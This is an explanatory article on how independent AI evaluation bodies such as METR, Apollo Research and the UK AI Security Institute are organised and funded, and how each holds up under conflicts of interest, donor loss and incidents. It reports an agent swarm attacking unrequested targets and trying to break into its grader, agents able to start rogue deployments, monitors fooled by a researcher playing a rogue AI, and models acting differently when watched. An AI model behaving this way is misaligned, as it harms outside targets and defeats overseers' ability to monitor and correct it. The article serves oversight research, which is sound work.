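# Independent AI evaluation bodies: how they are organised and funded, and how each model holds up under pressure

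## What evaluation bodies do and what independence means

An AI evaluation body is an organisation outside an AI developer that tests the developer's models, or assesses its safety practices, and reports what it finds. The developers are the companies that build the most advanced models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They test their own models too, and know far more about them than any outsider does. But a developer that finds a serious problem in its own model may have to delay a product, so governments, customers and the public have good reason to want a second opinion.

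An independent evaluation is expensive and requires some cooperation from the company being evaluated. Most of the argument about evaluation bodies follows from those two facts. Some people want donors to fund the work, while others favour the developers, a shared fund with many contributors, or the state.

### The kinds of work

The most familiar job is testing a model before its release. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the institute's first years, still describes the process well. In automated tests, evaluators give the model large sets of questions and tasks, and a second model grades the answers against criteria that experts wrote. In agent tests, they give the model software tools and a goal, often a "capture the flag" exercise in which it has to find something hidden on a target computer. Red-teamers, specialists playing the part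 of an attacker, spend hours trying to get dangerous help out of the model. In "uplift" studies, researchers compare how well people do a task with the AI and with ordinary tools such as a search engine. The institute planned to run these tests in tiers. A light automated round would take one or two weeks, including the write-up, and a worrying result would trigger slower work by experts, lasting several weeks at the top tier.

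Such tests mostly establish the minimum a model can do, because a more skilful user may get more out of it than the evaluators did. The institute thought the science too young for anyone to certify a model as safe. Testing only the finished model can also miss risks. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the London evaluator Apollo Research, points out that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and that many risks depend as much on the monitoring and procedures around the model as on the model itself. Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, kept the tasks the same and varied who the model appeared to be talking to. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, September 2026) reports that the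 effects were small on average, but that models gave more cautious answers when the user appeared to be an AI lab employee.

A second job is reviewing a developer's own risk report, which explains how dangerous the company thinks its models are and why it thinks its safeguards suffice. The evaluator checks whether the evidence, including any confidential evidence the company is willing to show, supports the report's conclusion, and might not run any new tests. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, carried out several such reviews for Anthropic in the year to October 2026.

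Auditing a whole company is broader still. An auditor checks whether the monitoring covers everywhere the company runs its models, whether staff follow the written policy, and who acts when somebody raises an alarm. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise to match every role on the development team and that, above all, it needs to talk to people. He considers a million documents about as useful to an auditor as none. There is no agreed standard yet for what a rigorous audit of an AI developer involves, so "audit" has a less precise meaning here than in accounting.

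The last job is investigating incidents after they happen. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to break into the system that graded their performance. METR investigated what is now called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, partly named after the company that hosts much of the world's shared AI software. An investigator has to reconstruct events from logs and interviews, and the developer usually controls access to both. Apollo Research noted that the trouble began well before there was a finished model to test, so no pre-release evaluation could have caught it.

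Outsiders often confuse these jobs. After METR's early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, some people took it for an auditor. METR replied that it had "not intended to claim to have audited anything", or to claim to provide meaningful oversight. It described the work as informal pilots and research collaborations. A statement that outside experts tested a model can be true even when the testing was very limited. In the GPT-4 case, the evaluators, then part of an organisation called the Alignment Research Center, could not fine-tune the model (train it further to bring out hidden abilities) and never had access to the version that OpenAI released. There was also no formal expectation that their findings would affect the decision to release.

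### Four dependences

Nearly everyone in this debate favours independence, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Developers tend to think first of money. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, nor depend on it financially or operationally. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) starts from judgement instead. It defines an evaluation as independent when evaluators can choose their methods, interpret their results and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers, data and model access. It also requires that evaluators be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep operating over time.

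It is useful to break this down into four things on which a body can depend.

An evaluation body's financial independence depends on who could end its work by withdrawing money or in-kind support. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as a resource that the evaluator controls for as long as the grant lasts, but free credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control, since the provider can withdraw them.

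**Access to models and information.** Because the developer owns the model, it decides which version outsiders see, how long they have access, which internal documents they receive, and how much of what they learn they may publish, unless a law or contract requires otherwise.

**Staff and careers.** The field is small, and people move between developers and evaluators. Someone who hopes to work at a company soon, or has friends there, has a reason to go easy on it that can't be seen in an evaluator's budget. In Krywko's article, Chiodo worries that evaluators who work inside a company will get a badge and a desk, go to Friday drinks, and come to find criticism awkward. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" in the same article.

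An evaluation body with no legal right to enter a company or demand its records needs the company's consent, which the company can withdraw. A state body may have these rights, but it then depends on the government that granted them.

The GPT-4 pilot is a simple case of a body that was free in one respect and bound in another. METR takes no funding from AI companies, though it does use free model access from them. Yet the early pilots took place under a non-disclosure agreement, and the evaluators had no right to tell anyone outside the labs what they had found. OpenAI did not need to pay them to control what the public heard. (The terms have changed since: METR will publish the results of the risk assessments it now does at Anthropic.)

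Government bodies can also take part in an evaluation without having full control of it. In a 2025 joint exercise between national AI safety institutes, Kenya's institute built test tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the UK led the testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model, though they note that this does not settle whether Kenya could have repeated the evaluation alone. They give the EU AI Office as an example of the reverse, a body that runs tests others designed.

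### The main bodies

The evaluation bodies discussed most often in 2026 differ in legal form. METR is a donor-funded nonprofit, while the UK and US institutes are parts of government departments.

| Body | Legal form | Main source of money | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Donations | Measures what AI agents can do, reviews developers' risk assessments, investigates incidents |
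| Transluce | Nonprofit | Philanthropic grants | Studies model behaviour and builds tools for doing so |
| Apollo Research | Private research organisation | Philanthropic grants at its start; it now also offers a monitoring product | Tests for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer |
| Epoch AI | Nonprofit | Grants and donations, with some commissioned research | Builds benchmarks and tracks trends in AI |
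| SecureBio | Nonprofit | Philanthropic grants | Tests whether models could help someone cause biological harm |
| AVERI (AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute) | Nonprofit | Donations | Works on how outside audits of developers should function |
| UK AISI (AI Security Institute) | Part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Taxpayers | Tests models before and after release |
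| US CAISI (Center for AI Standards and Innovation) | Part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology | Federal budget | Tests models and develops standards under agreements with developers |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission | EU budget | Supervises developers of general-purpose models under EU law |

Ordinary businesses, including the consultancy Accenture, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the security assessor Schellman, also offer some form of AI evaluation. Curi (2026) observed in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that part of the testing industry grew out of efforts to market new models by showing how well they do at coding and mathematics. Booz Allen's head of AI complained to her that many evaluations still measure little besides performance and leave out, for example, how often a model writes insecure code.

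### Why the question became urgent in autumn 2026

Most of this was a specialist concern until September 12, 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive published an essay on the pace of AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI and because the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident had shown what a misaligned swarm might do if it were more capable. Since a promise to slow down is worth little if nobody can check it, the plan's first step was for each leading developer to take in "embedded evaluators", outsiders with access close to an employee's. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Anthropic committed to this step immediately,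 without waiting for the other developers.

Amodei cited bank supervision as a precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. The comparison is helpful but limited, because a public authority backs bank supervisors, whereas Anthropic's evaluators were there because Anthropic invited them.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment the same day. A rush followed to settle who the evaluators would be. Some White House officials and AI executives thought the established groups were too close to the leading companies, Curi reported, and the administration preferred that the industry find ways to police itself. On September 18, Anthropic announced a partnership with Accenture in which each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there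 were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

On September 29 the pledge spread across the industry, in a weaker form. Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's new official term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, set out its four layers of control:

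1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

The Accord created no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding, and Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

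The third layer is the weak point. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the signatories never defined who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai's firm sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the objection is sound, and OpenAI soon provided an example. On November 16 it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and the interpretability company Goodfire. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers judged that the programme fell far short of what the company had promised. OpenAI had measured itself against the Accord, which was looser than Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026),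 in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners and found it plausible that OpenAI had met its commitments under the Accord, but not Altman's pledge.

Anthropic gave a METR team employee-like access in October, and named SecureBio as another of its evaluators. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include auditing and embedded evaluators. If something like it passes, the law could be modelled on whatever pay and governance arrangements the evaluation bodies have by then.

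### Four stresses

Almost any arrangement works while the findings are mild and everyone is on good terms. The funding models differ in how well they hold up under pressure, and four kinds of pressure matter most.

A *conflict of interest* is a tie of money, career or loyalty that could bias an evaluator's judgement, whether or not it does. The field is so small that no body can avoid such ties, so it would be unreasonable to require that a body have none. A body holds up under pressure if it finds and discloses its ties, keeps the people who have them off the work they could affect (recusal), and still publishes findings that hurt the party it is tied to. METR, for example, commits to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports on companies.

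*Leadership failure* occurs when a body's leaders leave suddenly, lose the trust of outsiders, or use the body for their own ends. Someone other than the developer under evaluation or a single dominant funder should have both the power and the will to replace them, and work already under way should still be published. A body whose access depends on one founder's friendships may fail here even if its accounts are in order.

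An *urgent incident* is an event in which harm is spreading, or evidence is disappearing, faster than an ordinary evaluation can proceed. The UK institute's lightest tier of testing was meant to take a week or two, and a swarm of agents attacking outside systems would do harm before that testing finished. To respond effectively, a body needs people, money and permission to enter before an incident begins. It then has to deliver findings early enough to affect decisions, and it must not gain access by agreeing to be lenient with the company.

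*Mission drift* is a gradual shift in a body's work away from its founding purpose, without an open decision to change that purpose. It is the slowest of these pressures and the hardest to see. A body can change its work without drifting. METR, for example, once gave its top priority as the science of evaluation and wrote that it did not need to be an auditor to succeed at that. By October 2026 it had a team inside Anthropic assessing risk, but the same early statement had said that METR might expand into third-party evaluation. The statement had also listed what the choice would depend on, including whether governments required such work and whether companies would give enough access. A body resists drift if outsiders can compare its present work with its stated purpose in this way, and if someone with authority over it has to answer for the difference.

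## The case for donor-funded nonprofits

The argument for funding evaluators through donations is that a charity can publish a bad result without losing income, because the developer was never paying it, whereas a firm that sells evaluations to developers may lose a customer. METR makes this argument for itself in *Why donate?*, a public appeal that links its trustworthiness to "a wide range of independent donors". It also credits independent funding with letting it pursue the research it thinks most promising.

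That freedom to choose may matter as much as the lack of a client. METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source programmers and found that they systematically overestimate how much AI tools help their productivity. Companies that sell coding tools had little reason to commission the trial. METR also found that the length of task an AI agent can complete had doubled about every seven months for six years. That research has no obvious customer either, because anyone can use the figure once METR has published it, so each possible buyer does better to wait for somebody else to pay. Economists call such a thing a public good, and markets tend to supply too little of it.

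The problem is worse for the most severe risks. If a developer lost control of its AI agents, much of the harm would fall on people outside the company, so the company has less reason than the public to pay for measuring that risk. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 is the best example of what gifts can pay for. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its donors, describes the work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and shared non-public information, such as how they use those models in-house. METR examined what the agents could do, whether they would attempt harmful actions, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It drew on six benchmarks, incidents the companies reported privately, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure.

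METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running against a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

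No single developer had an obvious reason to buy that report, since it also covered three competitors. METR also took the unusual approach of assessing how the companies used their agents over a period, rather than testing one model at its release. METR considers this much more promising for finding misalignment, but a developer with a launch date to meet would more naturally ask for the release test. Still, all four companies agreed to take part, so they saw some value in it and might conceivably have paid for it together.

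### How METR grew

METR began as ARC Evals, a project inside the Alignment Research Center, where its staff ran the early GPT-4 tests. According to METR's *Updates*, the team announced in September 2023 that it would leave the center, and on December 4 it became a separate nonprofit under its present name.

METR's first large grant came in October 2024 from the Audacious Project, a group of donors housed at TED, the conference organisation. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* puts the total at about $38 million for Canary, its joint project with the research institute RAND. About $17 million of that was for METR to develop ways of testing whether AI systems can act as autonomous agents, and to help companies and governments run the tests. RAND concentrated on misuse by people.

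On August 14, 2026, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, more than four times its share of the Audacious money. It planned to spend this on work including risk assessments, incident investigations, tests of developers' monitoring systems, and tracking how far AI was speeding up its own development.

METR lists a varied group of donors, including established foundations such as Pew and Packard, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, technology founders, and pooled charitable funds such as those of Longview Philanthropy. It also lists the UK government's AI Security Institute. METR earns a small part of its income under a technical assistance contract, advising the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI.

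The developers give METR free model access as tokens, the units of text by which companies measure and bill model use. METR uses these tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so losing them would leave it with a budget shortfall.

### The rule on employees' gifts

METR used to accept donations from people who worked at AI developers, within limits. In *FYI*, a 2025 fundraising post, it excluded senior decision-makers and said the gifts had to make up less than half of its funding. By 2026 it had tightened the rule, and it now "cannot accept donations made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". "At the direction of" presumably covers an employee who asks a charitable fund to make the gift.

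METR's donation page gives no date or reason for the change, which must have come between the 2025 post and the page's 2026 version. The post suggests a motive, because it listed employees' gifts and free model access as examples of the "conflicting incentives" to which METR was not immune. METR has since given up the gifts but kept the free access. This makes practical sense, since other donors can replace an employee's money but only the developer can supply its model.

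The old ceiling was loose. It would have allowed a body to draw 49% of its money from the staff of companies it evaluates, leaving it in serious trouble if those people stopped giving. Not every evaluator has adopted METR's ban. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* still permits such gifts if Transluce discloses their share of its revenue. The ban also fails to satisfy critics such as Bak-Coleman (2026), who doubts in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that routing AI wealth through a charity removes its influence on an evaluator.

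### Epoch AI's largest donor

METR's list of supporters doesn't include amounts, while Epoch AI publishes both names and amounts. Epoch AI's *Funders* covers donations of $70,000 or more, and the gifts with a stated amount total about $50.1 million from June 2022 to October 2026.

| Donor | Total listed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $47.85 million | 95.6% |
| Survival & Flourishing Fund | $0.65 million | 1.3% |
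| Jaan Tallinn | $0.60 million | 1.2% |
| Likith Govindaiah | $0.40 million | 0.8% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | $0.20 million | 0.4% |
| Sentinel Bio | $0.17 million | 0.3% |
| Girish Sastry | $0.10 million | 0.2% |
| Carl Shulman | $0.10 million | 0.2% |

Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker, supplied about 96% of the listed money. Almost half of its total came from a single gift of $22.7 million in October 2026, but Coefficient's share would still be 93% without that month's gifts.

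The figure somewhat overstates Epoch AI's reliance on Coefficient Giving. The list omits small donations and gives no amount for a grant from Schmidt Sciences. Even if that grant were $5 million, Coefficient Giving's share would only fall to 87%. The donation figures also exclude Epoch AI's income from commissioned work, including benchmark work for OpenAI.

Another measure of concentration is the number of equal-sized donors that would be just as concentrated. It equals one divided by the sum of the squares of each donor's share. Eight donors giving the same amount would score eight, but Epoch AI's eight donors score about 1.1, so for practical purposes it has one donor.

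Coefficient Giving funds not only Epoch AI but also Redwood Research, one of the two groups that OpenAI brought in after the Hugging Face incident. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. If Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, several evaluators could be weakened at once, so a government or developer that counted them as separate sources of scrutiny would be overcounting.

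Donor counts can also overstate how diversified a nonprofit's funding is. The Audacious Project brings together many foundations and individuals, but they support a cohort of projects through a common process. METR's $17 million may therefore have come from many donors but depended on a single decision.

### How a body survives a lost donor

Whether a donor-funded evaluator can survive losing a donor depends largely on the conditions on its gifts, the length of its grants, the size of its reserves, and the share of its income that comes from its largest donor.

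A charity can spend an unrestricted gift on anything within its mission, but it can spend a restricted gift only on the purpose agreed with the donor. In March 2026 Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres, and if that gift is restricted in the usual way, Epoch AI could not use it to pay its benchmark team. But only three of Coefficient Giving's nine gifts have a named purpose, and together they come to $3.4 million, or 7% of what it gave. Unrestricted money is especially valuable to an evaluator because it can pay for work on incidents that nobody foresaw when the grant was agreed. Donations that reach METR through the giving platform every.org are unrestricted.

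Grant length determines how much warning a body gets before it loses funding. If a donor loses interest with three years left on a grant, the body can still pay its staff for some time, provided the agreement obliges the donor to keep paying. Length also determines how much a headline sum provides each year, because donors often pay commitments in instalments. METR's $71 million in commitments would provide $35.5 million a year if donors paid it over two years, but $14.2 million a year if they paid it over five.

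Reserves are usually measured in months: the money a body can freely spend, divided by what it spends in a month. The largest donor's share is that donor's gifts divided by total income over the same period. The two measures belong together. If a body was breaking even before it lost its largest donor, and changes nothing afterwards, its reserves will last for

months of reserves ÷ largest donor's share.

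A hypothetical evaluator spends $1 million a month and takes in the same amount, 60% of it from one foundation. It has $9 million in the bank, but $3 million of that is restricted to a named project, which leaves $6 million in usable reserves, or six months of spending. If the foundation doesn't renew its grant, income falls to $400,000 a month, and the reserves can cover the missing $600,000 for ten months. A director who counted the whole $9 million would expect fifteen months and start looking for new donors too late.

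With the same reserves, the result varies greatly with the donor's share:

| Largest donor's share | Monthly gap | Months until the reserves run out |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $250,000 | 24 |
| 60% | $600,000 | 10 |
| 96% | $960,000 | About 6 |

The last row uses Epoch AI's donor share but none of its other finances. The director in the 60% case could also cut spending. Cutting it by a fifth would reduce the gap to $400,000 and make the reserves last 15 months. But it would probably mean losing staff, and because the remaining restricted gifts would protect some projects, the cuts would fall on everything else. If the foundation had announced its decision with 18 months of payments left, the evaluator would have had 28 months, even without cuts.

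Reserves also have to hold their value when the body needs them. Epoch AI invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares, reasoning that any gains would come in scenarios where its work matters most. That is a sensible hedge against an AI boom, in which salaries and computing costs might rise, but it would work badly in a crash. Stan reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but only if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned share listings. A fall in AI shares could therefore reduce an evaluator's savings and its donations at the same time.

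Success with a large donor can put off small ones, which complicates the obvious remedy of finding more donors. A reader who replied to METR's *FYI* praised METR's work but advised individual donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct charity to where it does most good, to consider giving elsewhere. One reason was that the Audacious grant suggested METR could raise money outside the movement. This advice is reasonable for each donor, but if enough of them follow it, METR's income becomes more concentrated.

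A dominant donor can also have influence without leaving. Staff who know that one foundation pays nearly all their salaries may avoid work it would dislike, even if it never interferes. Epoch AI asks before taking on a partner whether it will keep full editorial independence over what it publishes. That protects a finished report better than it protects the choice of what to study. The defence of donor funding has to be a comparative one here: a foundation may have pet subjects, but it isn't the company under evaluation, and it usually has no product waiting on the result. (Some donors do hold shares in AI companies, which weakens this defence.)

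### Limits that the defenders concede

To judge developers' increasingly complex safety arguments, METR needs people who might otherwise work for those developers. In *FYI*, it said that fundraising partly constrained its recruitment, given the "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies. METR's *Careers* advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", but a charity has no shares to give its staff, and equity can be a large part of what a developer offers. When the industry's pay rises, donors must also give more to fund the same number of evaluators.

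These bodies are therefore small. METR lists about 25 technical staff. In October 2026, six METR employees began working in Anthropic's offices (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Placing teams of that size at all four companies in the Frontier Risk Report would take 24 people, leaving almost nobody to do research or investigate an incident. Even the $71 million in new commitments is less than 4% of the $2 billion or more that Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest in their partnership.

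A small body with access to several developers must also protect their secrets. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but donors who want it to work inside more companies will have to pay for security as well as researchers.

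More donations would help least with access. METR's staff have tested the systems that watch for misbehaving AI agents inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and found new weaknesses at each. METR reports that a researcher playing a rogue AI at Anthropic disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort, although monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the notes and brainstorming. Nobody could have learned this from outside, and METR needed Anthropic's consent to work inside. Anthropic's current terms also let it require redactions. Donors could pay for METR's tokens if the developers stopped providing them for free, but they cannot make a developer let METR in.

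## The case for letting developers pay

In the developer-paid model, the company chooses its evaluator and pays the bill. A single contract provides both the money and the permission to evaluate, and the developer can sign it without waiting for a foundation to approve a grant or a parliament to pass a law.

Evaluation capacity needs to grow quickly because existing evaluators already have more work than they can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists rapid growth in the number of auditors among the field's most urgent needs. It calls for both for-profit and nonprofit auditors, partly so that the public doesn't have to rely on governments alone for expertise and capacity. A firm with paying clients can hire ahead of demand and recover the cost from later fees, whereas a charity usually has to raise the money first.

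Fairness is another argument for having developers pay. A charity that pays to find out whether a new model is dangerous is covering part of the cost of making that model. If the developer pays instead, checking becomes a cost of production, and companies that build riskier systems have to buy more of it. This is a good argument for using developers' money, but a weaker one for letting each developer choose who receives it, because developers would also pay under a compulsory levy.

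The usual precedent is financial auditing. Companies with publicly traded shares pay the accounting firms that check their books, and investors rely on the results. But this arrangement depends on extensive law. A listed company can dismiss its auditor but must still be audited. Accounting standards define what the auditor has to check, and investors can sue over a negligent audit. In the United States, independent directors hire the auditor, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects accounting firms and can bar them from the work. Congress created the PCAOB only in 2002, after huge frauds at Enron and WorldCom, both clients of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. The precedent therefore supports developer payment under strong rules, most of which do not yet exist for AI.

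### Anthropic and Accenture

The agreement that Anthropic announced with Accenture on September 18, 2026 is the largest commitment so far to developer-paid evaluation. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. This includes evaluating and red-teaming models, testing their safeguards, and assessing their alignment by looking for signs that they pursue aims their developer did not intend. Anthropic expects the evaluators to track its decisions about building and deploying models and to speak directly to staff, but accepts that it remains responsible for the models' safety.

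Each company only "expects" to invest its $1 billion or more, so it could end up investing less. Accenture's billion is also its own money, not a fee, and Anthropic could spend part of its billion on tools or training. Still, Anthropic's share alone comes to $200 million a year if spread evenly over the five years.

Accenture's size helps its independence in one respect, because judged on the fees alone, it could afford to write a damning report and lose Anthropic as a client. It takes in roughly $70 billion a year, so even if all $200 million reached it as fees, Anthropic's evaluation work would supply about 0.3% of its revenue. A nonprofit with the same contract might depend on it for nearly its whole budget.

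The fees are probably a smaller tie than the much broader commercial partnership with Accenture that Anthropic announced in December 2025, nine months before the evaluation agreement. The two companies formed an Accenture Anthropic Business Group, with its own teams and sales strategy, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in what Amodei called its largest deployment ever. They also agreed to develop products together for banks, hospitals and governments, and to invest jointly in a centre for designing more.

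If Faculty's team found a new Claude model quietly inserting flaws into the code it writes, Accenture would badly want to know, because its own developers and clients use Claude to write code. But it would have less reason to want everyone else to know, because it sells services built on Claude. It would therefore probably be frank with Anthropic in private and careful in public, which would be useful to Anthropic but would not give outsiders the verification that Amodei promised them. Accenture's understanding of how businesses use AI is a qualification for the job, as Anthropic says, but Accenture gained much of that understanding by selling AI to those businesses.

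Here the accounting precedent counts against the agreement. US securities rules forbid an accounting firm from having a direct business relationship with a company it audits, beyond providing professional services or buying the company's products as an ordinary customer. A joint business group with jointly developed products would fail that test. (Accenture knows this history better than most, having begun as the consulting arm of Arthur Andersen.)

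Evaluators themselves want a similar rule. On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wrote that developers should not own or govern the organisations they embed, and that these organisations "should not have other significant commercial business with them". That last condition seems to rule out Accenture. The Forum has its own interest in the rule, because excluding the big consultancies would reduce competition for its twelve member organisations, many of which Bak-Coleman traces to effective altruist funding. But accounting regulators, who don't share that interest, reached much the same rule.

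*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company will pay for the work itself but thinks that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources, neither of which exists yet. The lack of alternatives is a fair reason to start with direct payment now. The risk is that a stopgap with a five-year budget will give some firms a reason to defend it. By 2031, Accenture may have spent a billion dollars on the assumption that developers will keep hiring firms like it.

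### Rules for auditors whom developers pay

Brundage and colleagues share some of this unease. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit. In the meantime, they propose rules that could apply to any auditor, regardless of who pays it.

Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with developers. Disclosure lets readers discount a report, but the relationship remains. For example, Accenture and Anthropic advertised their partnership, but this did not improve Accenture's incentives.

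Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a friendly auditor. Without them, a developer could invite three evaluators to bid and hire whichever asked for the least access or would let it cut the most from the final report. If all three had to work on the same terms, the developer couldn't get better terms by choosing one over another, though it could still pick the one with a reputation for being lenient.

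Cooling-off periods would require auditors to wait before taking a job at a developer, and former developer employees to wait before auditing. An auditor could then no longer expect a job offer from the client soon after a favourable report. Because the field is so small, these waits would also keep some of the best-qualified people out of work they could do well, so the length of the period matters a lot.

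The most consequential proposal is a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. At present, an evaluator that goes easy on a client risks little except embarrassment. Under this proposal, an evaluator that was lenient with one developer could lose all its other clients too. Brundage and colleagues also want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of how good the audits are.

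The Forum's letter deals more directly with pay. Its signatories asked evaluators to refuse any payment or reward that depends on the findings, but not to refuse developers' money altogether. Most companies would find a bonus for a clean report too crude, so the pressure is more likely to come when the contract is up for renewal. The signatories partly anticipated this by asking for mechanisms that would assure evaluators of continued funding after an unflattering report. A five-year contract that the developer can't cancel would go some way towards this, but the evaluator would still have to worry about renewal in the fifth year.

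### What an audit can establish

An honest auditor can still mislead the public if people think the audit was more thorough than it was. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. The last column applies each level to a hypothetical developer's claim that it monitors every AI agent working inside the company.

| Level | What the auditor can conclude | The monitoring claim |
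|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly whether a particular system has certain properties, with heavy reliance on information from the company | The monitor caught the test attacks on the system that the auditor saw |
| AAL-2 | Whether the company's wider practices support its claims, with more non-public evidence and less reliance on its word | Internal records and staff interviews fit the claim that the monitor covers the agents |
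| AAL-3 | Whether the claims hold across the relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | The auditor has checked coverage throughout the company, but a determined deception might still succeed |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything significant | The company is not hiding a significant group of unmonitored agents |

AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for all frontier developers. They want the most advanced companies to reach AAL-2 soon. The two highest levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so auditors still have to trust the developer on some points.

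People use the word "audit" loosely, and the levels help correct this, but they have little to do with who pays. A higher level gives more protection against a developer that hides things, but not against an auditor that sees a problem and plays it down. An AAL-2 audit would be deep, but the auditor would still have a conflict of interest if it had a large stake in the client's products.

One of the technical recommendations may make the payment problem worse. Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a developer changes its systems. They want findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold, and they want continuous monitoring between the deeper reviews. This is sensible, but it makes the developer a permanent client. An auditor with staff and software inside a developer all year has more to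 lose from a dispute than one that visits once a year.

AVERI, the donor-funded institute that led the work, does not rely on audit fees itself. Several of its co-authors work for organisations that might carry out the audits, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the commercial product-testing company UL Solutions. They may well be right about how much auditing is needed, but many of them would also benefit from the demand. (Authorship did not commit anyone to every claim in the paper.)

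### Companies that sell to the companies they assess

Few specialist evaluators in late 2026 closely resemble accounting firms. OpenAI's four outside assessors include a nonprofit that takes no fee and a company that OpenAI reportedly considered buying.

Goodfire is a venture-backed company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Anthropic invested in its 2025 funding round. Goodfire's researchers will use its software platform to examine OpenAI's models during training and help debug them. They will share their findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work but was glad that OpenAI would get more help with interpretability. He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire had declined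 because it thought it could do more good if it was not bought.

Goodfire's founders deserve credit for the refusal. But investors in a venture-backed company expect to sell their shares eventually, and the AI developers are among the most likely buyers. An evaluator might therefore go easy on a developer that pays it nothing, to stay on good terms with a possible buyer. A rule about fees would not cover this conflict. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, two of the safeguards that Brundage and colleagues recommend. Such disclosures ought to cover a possible sale.

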